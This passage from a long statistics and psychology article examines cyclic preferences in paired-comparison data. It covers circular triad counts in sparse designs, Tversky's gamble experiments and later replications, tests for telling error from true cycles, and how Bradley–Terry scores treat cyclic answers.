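Suppose an assessor compares 100 random pairs drawn from 100 items. She gives more than three times as many answers as a listener in the sound experiment but covers only 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs. The same calculation gives an expected total of about 1.3 closed triads. With an error rate of 10%, she has about a one-in-nine chance of producing a circular triad. If the 100 pairs come from 1,000 items, the expected number of closed triads falls to about 0.001, and fewer than one assessor in 8,000 would produce a circular triad.

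| Design | Answers | Expected closed triads | Expected circular triads at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 items, all pairs | 15 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 12 items, random pairs | 30 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| 14 items, all pairs | 91 | 364 | 33 |
| 100 items, random pairs | 100 | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 items, random pairs | 100 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The error rate is the same in every row, so the differences come almost entirely from the number of comparisons per item. For *m* random pairs among *n* items, the expected number of closed triads is roughly (4/3)(*m*/*n*)³. Halving the comparisons per item therefore divides the expected number of closed triads by eight. To get about 20 closed triads from 1,000 items, an assessor would have to make roughly 2,500 comparisons.

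Looking for longer cycles helps a little with 100 items. A random set of 100 pairs contains, on average, about 1.8 loops of four items, each of which could turn out to be a cycle. With 1,000 items, loops of any length are rare. If the pairs contain no loop, some ranking will fit the answers even if the assessor tosses a coin every time. Singh and Davidov (2026) similarly prove, in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, that without a loop the statistic in their tests of whether scores can explain the data is always zero.

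AI training data may contain no closed triads at all. This happens when each prompt has only two responses and annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Finding no cycles in such data is not evidence that the annotators were consistent.

Researchers can still learn from sparse data by combining counts from many assessors. Pokharel and colleagues show that if pairs are chosen at random, regardless of the answers, the share of closed triads that are circular is an unbiased estimate of the share in the complete design. In their simulations with 30 items, the average estimate was correct even when only a fifth of the pairs were available, although individual estimates varied more. A thousand assessors who each compared 100 random pairs among 100 items would have about 1,300 closed triads between them, which is enough to estimate an average rate of circular triads but not to judge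 any one person.

The three answers in each triad must come from the same assessor. Pooling different assessors' answers first would complete many more triads, but some of the circular triads could then be Condorcet cycles.

### Pairs that come from a ranking

Some data sets of pairwise comparisons begin as rankings. An assessor ranks several items, and the researchers then record a win for the higher item in every pair. Five ranked items give ten pairs, which can never form a cycle, because if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A also ranks above C. The same is true of pairs derived from ratings, apart from ties.

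The assessor may still have made errors. If she mistakenly puts the best of five items in fourth place, three of the ten pairs are wrong, but the answers are still transitive because they all come from one ranking. An error in a separate comparison changes only that answer, so it can contradict the others.

Kendall made this point in a later paper, describing paired comparisons as more general than rankings. He wrote that people may depart from a ranking because they are weighing several factors at once, and that one reason for using pairs is "to give such effects a chance to show themselves".

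Comparisons derived from a ranking contain no cycles, so contradictory answers had to be added artificially to *bernoulli_data*, a practice data set in BayesMallows, the software used on the sound data. The data set starts from assessors' rankings of 20 potatoes, which give 190 pairs per assessor. Each pair was then reversed with a probability of 10%, which raises the expected number of circular triads per assessor from zero to about 103 out of 1,140.

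Before comparing the consistency of two groups of annotators, we need to know how each group gave its answers. If one group ranked the responses and the other compared them in pairs, only the second could have produced cycles.

### How much a triad count can detect

Even in a complete design, *T* is a noisy measure. The classical theory, as Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe it, covers an assessor who decides every pair by tossing a coin. With six schools, she would produce five circular triads on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. The theory can be used to test whether someone is doing better than guessing, which is a low standard, but it doesn't give a margin of error for the coefficient of someone who is not guessing.

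Chatterjee and Bhattacharya show that the margin depends on how the answers arise. As the number of items *n* increases, the typical random variation in *T* grows in proportion to *n*^1.5 for coin tosses, *n*² for a constant error rate, and *n*^2.5 when some items tend to take part in more circles than others. A margin based on coin tosses can therefore be far too narrow. Their method for calculating confidence intervals works in all three cases, but its guarantee applies to large complete designs.

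Singh and Davidov tested how well a triad count detects preferences that really are cyclic. They simulated 30 items with ten comparisons of every pair, or 4,350 comparisons in total, and built a cyclic pattern into two triads. Each comparison recorded how much better one item was, rather than just which one won. They then compared three tests:

| Test | How often it detected the cyclic pattern |
|---|---|
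| Kendall and Babington Smith's count, using the winner of each pair | 7.8% |
| A similar count that also uses the size of each difference | 49.6% |
| Singh and Davidov's test, using all pairs together | 81.8% |

The classical count did little better than the 5% detection rate expected by chance at the usual significance level. One reason is that accidental circles can easily outnumber real ones. If 30 items are otherwise equally good, about 1,015 of their 4,060 triads will be circular by chance, with a standard deviation of about 28, so adding two real ones barely changes the count. The count also ignores whether a win was narrow or overwhelming.

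Singh and Davidov's test instead fits a score to every item, measures how far each pair's average result is from the difference between the two items' scores, and combines these gaps across all pairs. A large total shows that scores do not fully explain the data, although the underlying preferences may still be transitive.

The comparison favours the newer test in one respect, because most assessors give only a choice, not the size of the difference. Singh and Davidov outline a version for choices alone, based on the Bradley–Terry model, but say that finding a more powerful test for them remains an open problem.

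They also find limits that better statistics alone cannot remove. In large designs, their overall test cannot detect cyclic patterns if the number of cyclic triads grows more slowly than the number of items. If no pair is compared more than once, as is usual for a single assessor, the researcher cannot separate cyclic preference from random error without knowing in advance either how noisy the answers are or which items are likely to be involved in cycles.

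## Telling error from a preference that really is cyclic

Cyclic answers can come from ordinary errors or from a sensible rule that an assessor applies correctly. Researchers have to repeat the questions to tell which, and psychologists have argued since 1969 about how to interpret the repeated answers.

### A sensible rule that leads in a circle

An employer may care most about intelligence but know that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than three points, she hires the higher scorer. Otherwise she treats them as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied this kind of rule in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) and called it a lexicographic semiorder. The assessor compares two items on the most important attribute and uses the second attribute only if the difference on the first is below some threshold.

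Tversky designed five gambles to reveal people who choose this way. Each pays a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose an assessor first compares the chances of winning and ignores differences of 2/24 or less. Gambles a and b differ by 1/24, so she takes a for its bigger prize. Gambles b and d differ by 2/24, so she takes b, also for its bigger prize. But a and d differ by 3/24, so she takes d for its better chance. She has chosen a over b, b over d and d over a.

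If she applies the rule to all ten pairs, each gamble wins two comparisons, and five of the ten triads are circular. That is the maximum for five items, so Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is 0. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average 0.5. By this measure she looks less consistent than someone guessing, although she has made no errors and would give the same ten answers tomorrow.

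### Tversky's experiment

Tversky began with 18 Harvard undergraduates. He showed each gamble on a card, with the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so that the students could not calculate the average winnings exactly. In a first session they compared the four neighbouring pairs and the extreme pair, a and e, three times each. Eight students usually took the bigger prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs but the better chance in the extreme pair. Tversky invited them back.

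The students returned once a week for five weeks and judged all ten pairs four times in each session, so each student judged each pair 20 times. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember, and the students knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for money.

Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants had majority choices that violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky's test found the violation significant for five. A single ranking reported with errors cannot explain such majorities, except by chance in a small sample, because the more frequent answer to each pair follows the ranking as long as every error rate is below 50%.

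In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly. He said he went by the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. Yet the participants were nearly certain that their preferences were transitive.

Because Tversky selected people whose choices seemed likely to form a cycle, the experiment shows that stable cycles can occur but not how common they are. The cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 met the selection criterion with the original set. Only 6 met it when Tversky widened the gaps between the chances of winning, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes.

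In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected those who seemed to ignore small differences in ability and gave these 15 students new applicants spaced according to each person's estimated threshold. Their majority choices formed a cycle in 31% of triads, compared with the 20% he expected by chance if their preferences satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. When one student saw his own cycles, he said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but after hearing the rule explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

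### Switching between transitive orders

In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* that a majority of one person's answers over time can mislead just as a majority of voters can. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week at whichever of two places is closer to the room where she has just taught. The places are an alumni centre (A), a library (B) and a coffee shop (C). Her order from nearest to farthest is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays.

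These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, but one person holds them on different days. If the student offers her each pair equally often on each day, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she always picks the closer place, so her preferences on any one day are not cyclic.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer a different condition, the triangle inequality:

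1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The limits come from counting how many of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true in a transitive order, which is always one or two. The sum of the three probabilities is the average number of true statements, so it must stay between 1 and 2 however the person switches between orders. The professor's sum is 2, the upper limit. A person with a stable cyclic preference has a sum of 3 if she makes no errors, and 2.7 if she makes errors 10% of the time on every pair.

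This test is based on a mixture model, in which the assessor holds some transitive order at each moment, drawn at random from those she might hold, and reports it without error. With up to five items, the model fits a set of choice probabilities if and only if every triad satisfies the triangle inequality.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the new test to Tversky's data and found little evidence of cyclic preference. Six of the eight participants had choice proportions outside the limits, but only one violation was clear. Participant 1 chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, for a total of 2.15. With 20 answers per pair, chance could easily explain an excess of that size. The clear violation came from Participant 3, who chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time and e over a 75% of the time, for a total of 2.35. When all the triads are tested together, a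 result as extreme as Participant 3's would arise by chance about once in a hundred tests.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged every pair 20 times in three sets of five gambles: Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches or film rentals. One student violated the mixture model significantly in both cash sets, and nobody else did so in any set. Two significant results in 54 tests is about what chance would produce.

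Counting circular triads would have given a different impression. With the adjusted version of Tversky's gambles, the student who violated the model produced 29 circular triads over the 20 rounds, while another student whose choice proportions fitted the model perfectly produced 42.

### What choice proportions cannot show

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that weak stochastic transitivity is a poor test but found a similar fault in the triangle inequality. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on two-thirds of occasions, and have the opposite preferences on the rest. Her choice proportions would be identical to the professor's, but she would never hold a transitive order.

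Errors can also push a transitive person over the limit of 2. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives the example of a person with one fixed ranking, A, B, C, who makes 10% errors on A against B and on B against C, but 30% errors on A against C. This person chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and C over A with probability 0.3, which add up to 2.1.

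Testing the two conditions together is more informative than testing either alone, and the psychologist H. William Morrison recommended doing so in 1963. Errors at a rate below 50% pull every choice probability towards one half. If all three probabilities around a circle are above one half, errors can only have lowered their sum, so a sum above 2 cannot come from transitive orders. This holds whether the person keeps to one order or switches between several, provided that each pair has a single error rate below 50%. Participant 3's observed proportions for a, d and e are 60%, 100% and 75%, which are all above one half and sum to 2.35.

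Passing both tests doesn't rule out cyclic preferences. Suppose a person spends a third of the time with one cyclic preference, a third with the opposite one and a third with the order A, B, C. Birnbaum points out that her choice probabilities satisfy both conditions, although her preference is cyclic two-thirds of the time. To detect the cycles, a researcher needs to know which answers she gave together.

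### Measuring error by asking twice

In Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, the assessor answers the same pair twice within a short session, with other questions in between. Birnbaum assumes that her true preference may change between sessions but not within one, so if her two answers in a session differ, one of them must be an error.

Let *p* be the probability that the true preference is for the safer of two gambles, and θ the error rate for that pair. She can choose the safer gamble twice either by preferring it and making no errors, or by preferring the other one and making two:

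P(safer both times) = *p*(1 − θ)² + (1 − *p*)θ².

The chance that her two answers differ is 2θ(1 − θ), whichever gamble she truly prefers. We can therefore estimate the error rate from the share of reversals, without assuming that her preferences are transitive.

Birnbaum illustrated the method with data from *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007). In one part of that study, 327 people judged gambles like Tversky's, with prizes 100 times as large, and saw each pair twice. For one pair, 71 people (22%) changed their answer. Setting 2θ(1 − θ) equal to 0.22 gives an error rate of about 12%. The number who chose the safer gamble twice then gives a *p* of about 72%.

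| First and second answer | People | Expected if the two answers are independent | Expected under the true-and-error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer, safer | 181 | 143 | 181 |
| Safer, riskier | 40 | 78 | 35.5 |
| Riskier, safer | 31 | 69 | 35.5 |
| Riskier, riskier | 75 | 37 | 75 |

If people drew each answer afresh, about 146 of them would have changed their answer, twice as many as did. The true-and-error model fits well, and the same is true for the other nine pairs. However, the answers come from many people, and lasting differences between people are enough to make each person's two answers agree more often than independence predicts, so we cannot tell from the table how quickly any one person's preferences change.

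Birnbaum found better evidence about that in Regenwetter and colleagues' data. For 15 of the 18 students, answers from rounds close together in time agreed more than answers from rounds far apart. If the students had drawn a new preference order for every answer, the time between rounds would have made no difference.

To test for cyclic true preferences, the researcher presents all three pairs of a triad twice in each session. There are eight possible patterns of true preference, six transitive and two cyclic, and 64 possible combinations of the six answers. The researcher fits a model to the frequencies of these combinations to estimate an error rate for each pair and the share of sessions in which each true pattern held. She then refits the model without the two cyclic patterns. If the fit becomes significantly worse, transitive orders and errors alone cannot explain the answers.

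### How often people have cyclic preferences

Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only about 1% of people had a cyclic preference in a triad from the gambles just described. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, searched more thoroughly, testing 136 students with many repetitions. They used three sets of five gambles that shared the same prizes and probabilities. Under a lexicographic semiorder, a student who ignored a $4 difference in the smaller prize in one set should also ignore it in another. Each pair appeared twice in every block of questions, with the positions swapped.

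Birnbaum and Bahra looked at each student's most common pattern of answers to the neighbouring and extreme pairs. In 333 cases this pattern was the same for both positions, and only seven of these, from six students, were cyclic. One of these students gave the same cyclic pattern in 20 of 30 presentations, including both presentations in 7 of 15 blocks. Under a true-and-error model with only transitive orders, the probability of that many repeats was 0.003. That is strong evidence taken alone, but among 408 sets of answers one such result could be luck.

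Some students did switch orders. In the first of the three experiments, 10 of 51 students gave 20 perfectly consistent answers in one block and the exact opposite of all 20 in another. One student eventually reversed all 60 answers across the three sets. If these students had been drawing a new order for each answer, the chance of a complete reversal between two given blocks would have been below one in a million. They seem to have held one order for a while and then moved to another, like the professor, who keeps the same order all day.

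The linked sets also count against Tversky's explanation of the cycles. Only one student had cyclic answers in two sets that a single lexicographic semiorder could explain, and that student's choices violated another of the rule's predictions in 43 of 44 tests. Suppose gamble R pays $95 or $5, gamble S pays $55 or $20, and both have the same chance of paying the larger amount. A person using a lexicographic semiorder sees no difference in that chance, so raising or lowering it equally for both gambles should not affect her choice. But most students chose R when the chance was high and S when it was low. Birnbaum (2010) also found, in three other tests, that few people's choices fit any rule in this family. Some people may have stable cyclic preferences without using the rule Tversky proposed.

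Birnbaum's 2021 experiment comes closest to separating error, switching and cyclic preference in individuals. It used gambles with three equally likely prizes, which David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had designed for an earlier study. In one set of three, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. When the gambles are played independently, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

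Twenty-two people judged each pair twice in each of 30 sessions. Most people's choices were consistent with transitivity, but seven people showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence of changing their true preferences. In Butler and Pogrebna's original group of 100 people, Birnbaum had estimated that 11% of preference patterns were cycles in the direction just described and 18% in the opposite direction, so picking the likely winner cannot be the only source of cycles.

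The most favourable evidence for Tversky comes from *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed his gamble experiment and four replications, using individual data from 90 people. A more accurate test showed that three of Tversky's eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, whereas a 1985 correction of his statistics had left only one.

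Ranyard and colleagues also compared models that permit cycles with models that do not. For 26 of the 90 people, the best-supported model violated both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, though not necessarily in the same triad. For another 15, it violated only weak stochastic transitivity, which switching could explain. Thirteen of the 90 had passed a screening test for cyclic choices. Without them, the best-supported model violated both conditions for 19 of 77 people, about a quarter. The results ranged from none of the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment to 11 of 30 people in another study.

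These violations were also partly predictable. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues used people's choices in a screening session or a separate task to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. The best-fitting model violated it for 19 of the 29 people they picked out, compared with 4 of 31 others. Random errors would not carry over from one task to another, although a habit of switching between the same few preference orders might. The analysis used choice proportions, so it cannot show how often anyone gave a complete cycle within one session.

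The estimates run from about 1% to 25% or more, all with gambles that researchers had chosen to encourage cycles. How the chances were displayed may explain part of the range. Birnbaum and Bahra stated them as numbers of tickets, while Tversky's students judged them from discs. Birnbaum suggests that two nearly equal discs may look the same. But Regenwetter and colleagues also used discs and found hardly any cycles, so other differences must matter too.

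### What a design needs in order to tell them apart

Four hypothetical assessors each have a 10% error rate on every pair. The first has a fixed ranking. The second switches among the professor's three orders between sessions, and the third does so before every answer. The fourth has a cyclic preference. If each judges all three pairs twice per session, we can calculate what answers to expect from them.

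| True preference | Circle in a single pass | Same answer to a pair within a session | Same answer to a pair in different sessions | Same circle twice in a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 9% | 82% | 82% | 0.7% |
| Three rankings, switching between sessions | 9% | 82% | 54% | 0.7% |
| Three rankings, switching at every answer | 30% | 54% | 54% | 7% |
| Cyclic | 73% | 82% | 82% | 53% |

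A researcher can estimate the error rate by repeating pairs within a session, and detect slow switching by repeating them across sessions. Neither kind of agreement distinguishes a cyclic preference from a fixed ranking, because both are equally stable. To tell them apart, the researcher has to check whether the whole circle recurs. Over 30 sessions, the assessor with a cyclic preference would give the same circle twice in a session about 16 times, while the assessor with one ranking would most likely never do so.

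A single pass through the pairs is much weaker evidence of a cyclic preference than repeated passes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 assessors have a cyclic preference for a certain triad, the other 950 have a ranking, and everyone makes errors in 10% of their answers. In one pass, about 37 of the 50 and 86 of the 950 will answer in a circle. About 70% of the circles therefore come from errors by people with a ranking, even though a person with a cyclic preference is eight times as likely to answer in a circle. If every assessor answers the three pairs again in the same session, about 27 of the 50 and 6 of the 950 will give the same circle twice, so about 80% of the repeated circles come from people with a cyclic preference.

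The repeats have to be fresh judgements. If an assessor remembers her first answer and copies it, an accidental cycle will look like a stable preference. If she always favours whichever item comes second, repeating the pairs in the same positions will repeat the bias. Asking other questions between the repeats and swapping the items' positions reduce both problems. But if the repeats are too far apart, her preference may change within the session, and the true-and-error model would then count the change as error.

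Fast switching is the hardest case. An assessor who changes her mind before every answer has the same choice probabilities as one who is unsure about every pair, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from repeated answers alone. The researcher would also need to know what changed between the answers, as the student did once the professor had explained her timetable.

### From gambles to text and sound

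None of these experiments asked people to compare pieces of writing. Tversky also found cycles in choices between applicants, but each applicant was described by a few scores, and those who scored higher on the most important attribute scored lower on the others. A language model's answers to one prompt will rarely differ in such a regular way. The rates found with gambles are therefore poor estimates of how many annotators have cyclic preferences about text, and the true rate for ordinary items may well be lower.

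There is still reason to expect some preferences to be truly cyclic. Tversky proved a result about people who compare two items attribute by attribute and add up the advantages and disadvantages. With three or more attributes, their preferences are certain to be transitive only if every difference counts in strict proportion to its size. An annotator who barely penalizes small lapses in accuracy but heavily penalizes large ones does not meet this condition. She could weigh everything relevant, make no errors and still give cyclic answers for some sets of responses.

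Presentation probably also matters. Tversky argued that people are more likely to compare items attribute by attribute when the information is arranged that way, and to judge each item overall when they see them one at a time. Listeners hear sounds one after another, and annotators usually read long responses in turn, so both may lean towards overall judgements, which are always transitive. This is an inference from his theory, and only repeated comparisons of real sounds and texts could confirm it.

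Tversky mentions one precedent involving sound. In 1964 the psychologist Roger Shepard constructed a series of tones that listeners hear as rising step by step until it arrives back where it started, so their judgements of which tone is higher reliably form a cycle. But Shepard designed the tones to have this effect, and the listeners were judging pitch, not preference. The sounds in the cellist experiment were not designed to produce cycles, and each listener judged each pair only once, so nobody can say whether any of those 37 listeners' contradictions would have recurred.

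Repeating comparisons is also harder with text. One disc looks much like another, but an annotator may well recognise a response she read ten minutes ago and remember what she thought of it. Waiting several days would help her forget, but by then her preferences may have changed. A researcher could instead write new responses with the same mix of strengths and weaknesses, for example one that is accurate but long, one kind but vague, and one short but cold. If the annotator's choices form a cycle in the same direction with each new set, memory cannot be the reason.

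## What a single-score model does with cyclic answers

Whatever made an assessor's answers cyclic, most researchers then fit a model that gives each item a single score, usually the Bradley–Terry model. These scores can only place the items along a line, so they cannot match cyclic answers.

Suppose one assessor compares three items, A, B and C, judging each pair ten times. She chooses A over B 8 times, B over C 8 times and C over A 6 times. Her majority choices form a cycle, although C's lead over A is narrow.

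### Matching predicted wins to observed wins

Researchers fit the model by finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. If they raise one item's score slightly, the logarithm of that probability changes in proportion to the item's observed wins minus the wins the model predicts for it. At the best scores, this difference is zero for every item. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this match between predicted and observed wins the retrodictive criterion.

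In the example, A has 8 wins against B and 4 against C, which makes 12. B has 10 and C has 8. Only differences between scores matter, so we can give B a score of 0. A is then as far above B as C is below it, because A won two more than half of its 20 comparisons and C won two fewer. If A's score is *a*, its predicted wins must satisfy

10/(1 + exp(−*a*)) + 10/(1 + exp(−2*a*)) = 12.

The solution is about 0.27, so the fitted scores are 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. These scores give A 5.67 expected wins against B and 6.33 against C.

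With more items, a computer finds the scores by repeated adjustment. *MM algorithms for generalized Bradley–Terry models* (Hunter, 2004) describes the procedure, which Zermelo introduced in 1929. It works with strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores, and starts from any positive values. In each round, an item's new strength is its number of wins divided by a sum. Each comparison involving the item adds 1 divided by the two items' combined strength to that sum. If A, B and C all start at 1, the first round gives 1.2, 1 and 0.8, and later rounds approach the solution. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) rearranges the formula to reach the same scores, in some cases more than a hundred times faster.

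| Pair | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 57% |
| B over C | 80% | 57% |
| A over C | 40% | 63% |

The cycle shrinks the gaps between the fitted scores. On its own, the 8 to 2 result between A and B would put them 1.39 points apart, five times the fitted gap. But if B were also 1.39 points above C, A would beat C 94% of the time, and it won only 40%. The fitted gaps are smaller because they are a compromise between these results. Even so, the model's most confident prediction is that A beats C, when C won more often.

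All three predictions are off by the same 23 percentage points. The fitted model matches each item's total wins, so if A beats B more often than predicted, it must beat C less often than predicted by the same amount. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

### Different answers, same scores

If the number of comparisons per pair stays the same, the Bradley–Terry scores depend only on how many times each item wins. Hamilton and colleagues use cycles to prove a consequence of this. If we reverse one answer of each kind, A over B, B over C and C over A, each item loses one win and gains another, so its total, and therefore its score, does not change. We can do this several times with the example.

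| Answers | A over B | B over C | A over C | Wins for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 12, 10, 8 |
| Two circles reversed | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 12, 10, 8 |
| Four circles reversed | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 12, 10, 8 |

The majority choices in the middle row follow the ranking A, B, C. Those in the last row form a cycle in the opposite direction from the original. All three sets of answers produce the same scores.

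They also produce the same average loss, the quantity that training minimises. It is 0.675 per answer, slightly better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. A model with a separate probability for each pair, which gives the lowest possible loss, would reach 0.673 on the middle row and 0.558 on the original answers. A poor loss can therefore mean either that the assessor finds the items hard to tell apart or that she has clear preferences that scores cannot represent, and we can only tell which by comparing the loss with that of a more flexible model.

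When her choice probabilities are cyclic, the fitted order can depend on how often she compares each pair. Suppose her choice proportions stay the same, but she compares A with C 100 times instead of ten, so C wins 60 times and A wins 40. The fitted scores become −0.13 for A, 0 for B and 0.13 for C, which reverses the order. With 30 comparisons of A and C, all three items tie. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, extra comparisons of one pair would make the scores more precise but would not systematically change them.

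### Why consistent answers have no finite scores

Now suppose the assessor judges each pair once and chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. Her answers fit a ranking perfectly, yet there are no best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, because widening the gaps between the scores always improves the fit and so the scores grow without limit. When neighbouring items are one point apart, the model gives her three answers probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88. When they are three points apart, the probabilities rise to 0.95, 0.95 and more than 0.99.

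In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford stated the condition under which the comparisons give a single set of finite scores, once we fix a zero point. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, the assessor must have chosen at least one item from each group over an item from the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates his result that this condition is necessary and sufficient.

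Hunter explains the two ways the condition can fail. If nobody has compared the groups, the data contain no information about how far apart they are. If one group has won every comparison with the other, we can double the strengths of all its items, which adds about 0.69 to each of their scores. Answers within each group keep the same probabilities, while every answer between the groups becomes more probable, and doubling the strengths again always raises those probabilities further.

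A researcher can plan comparisons that link all the items, but this does not guarantee finite scores. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that the researcher can check whether the answers meet Ford's condition only after the assessor has given them.

Oddly, the condition means that a single assessor's answers give finite scores only if they contradict each other. We must be able to get from any item to any other by following her choices from winner to loser. If she chose A over B, some chain of choices must lead back from B to A, so every one of her answers must belong to a cycle or conflict with another answer about the same pair.

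With three items and one answer per pair, a single-score model can give only two results. It places the items infinitely far apart if the answers are transitive, and gives all three the same score if the answers form a circular triad.

The student who compared six schools is an intermediate case. Her answers followed the order London, Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan, Stockholm, except that she picked Barcelona over London. That one contradiction puts the first four schools in cycles, so the model places them at finite distances from each other. London and Paris tie, 1.10 points above St. Gallen and Barcelona, which also tie. Milan and Stockholm are in no cycle, so the model places Milan infinitely far below the first four and Stockholm infinitely far below Milan.

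Repeated comparisons of a single pair work in the same way, with the less frequent answers determining the fitted gap. If an assessor chooses A over B in 8 of 10 comparisons, the gap is 1.39 points. With 9 of 10 it is 2.20, and with 10 of 10 it is infinite. An assessor who only becomes more careful will appear to have stronger preferences, because the model can represent fewer errors only as a larger gap.

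The listeners in the sound experiment never judged a pair twice, so the nine who answered consistently have no finite Bradley–Terry scores of their own. The other 37 each have at least one cycle, but a listener's scores are finite only if her cycles together link all twelve sounds, or at least all those she heard.

### What priors and pooling do about it

One remedy is to add a prior, an assumption about which scores are plausible before we see any answers. Newman suggests one that is equivalent to giving each item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average item with a score of zero. These comparisons link all the items in both directions, so the answers always meet Ford's condition.

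With this prior, the three transitive answers produce scores of 0.91, 0 and −0.91. The assessor's answers determine the order, but the size of the gaps depends heavily on the prior. Doubling the number of imaginary comparisons shrinks the outer scores to 0.60 and −0.60. The prior matters much less in the example with ten answers per pair, where it moves A's score only from 0.27 to 0.25. Even with the prior, the model cannot represent a cycle, because it has only one score per item.

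Another remedy is to pool the answers of many assessors and fit one set of scores to all of them. The 46 listeners gave 1,380 answers between them, or about 21 for each pair of sounds. With that many answers, disagreements between listeners can create the contradictions that Ford's condition requires, even if each listener is consistent.

But pooling changes what the gaps mean. In the Vienna survey, London's 186 to 91 win over Paris would by itself put it 0.71 points ahead. The gap would be the same whether about two-thirds of the students firmly preferred London and the rest Paris, or every student wavered and chose London about two-thirds of the time. A pooled gap can reflect disagreement between people, error in each person's answers, or both. Crispino and colleagues pool information differently, by giving each listener her own latent ranking and assuming that these rankings cluster around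 a consensus.

### The fewest answers to reverse

In 1961, Patrick Slater proposed measuring inconsistency without scores, by finding the smallest number of answers we must reverse for some ranking to fit them all. The ranking that needs the fewest reversals is also an estimate of the assessor's order.

The student's answers need only one reversal to become consistent. Reversing her choice of Barcelona over London removes both of her circular triads, and no other single reversal does. Slater's criterion therefore recovers her full ranking, whereas the Bradley–Terry model left London tied with Paris and St. Gallen tied with Barcelona.

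If the assessor has a latent ranking, Slater's number cannot exceed the number of errors she made. It can easily be lower, because many errors produce no cycle. It also doesn't always show which answer was wrong. Reversing any one of the three answers in a single circular triad removes the cycle, so three different rankings fit equally well.

When the assessor has judged each pair several times, we can count the individual answers that a ranking contradicts. In the example with ten answers per pair, the ranking (A, B, C) contradicts 10 of the 30 answers: 2 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 6 for A and C. The next-best rankings, (B, C, A) and (C, A, B), contradict 14 each. Following the majority on every pair, which no ranking can do here, would still contradict 8 answers, so the circle accounts for only 2 of the 10.

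Singh (1976), in *A Note on Paired Comparison Rankings*, gives a ranking a penalty for each majority it reverses, equal to the square of the majority's margin divided by the number of times that pair was compared. Placing A above C adds (6 − 4)²/10, or 0.4, while reversing either of the other majorities adds (8 − 2)²/10, or 3.6. If the assessor has judged each pair once, every reversal adds 1 and the total is Slater's number.

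Finding the best ranking can take a lot of computing. Twelve items have about 479 million possible rankings. Some methods avoid checking them all, but no known method stays fast on every problem as the number of items grows.

The number of reversals measures how far the answers are from the nearest ranking. It counts mistakes only if the assessor has a ranking. Nurmi (2014), in *Are we done with preference rankings?*, applies Slater's rule to voters but also argues that preferences that fit no ranking can have reasonable grounds. A voter with such preferences may have given the answer that the rule reverses as deliberately as the others.

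### Splitting the answers into a transitive and a cyclic part

Slater's criterion counts reversals but ignores much of the detail in repeated answers. The method now known as HodgeRank, described in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008), keeps that detail. It starts with a number for each pair that measures how strongly the data favour one item over the other, then finds the scores whose differences fit these numbers with the smallest sum of squared errors. The score differences form the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

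The example can use log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B equal A's score minus B's.

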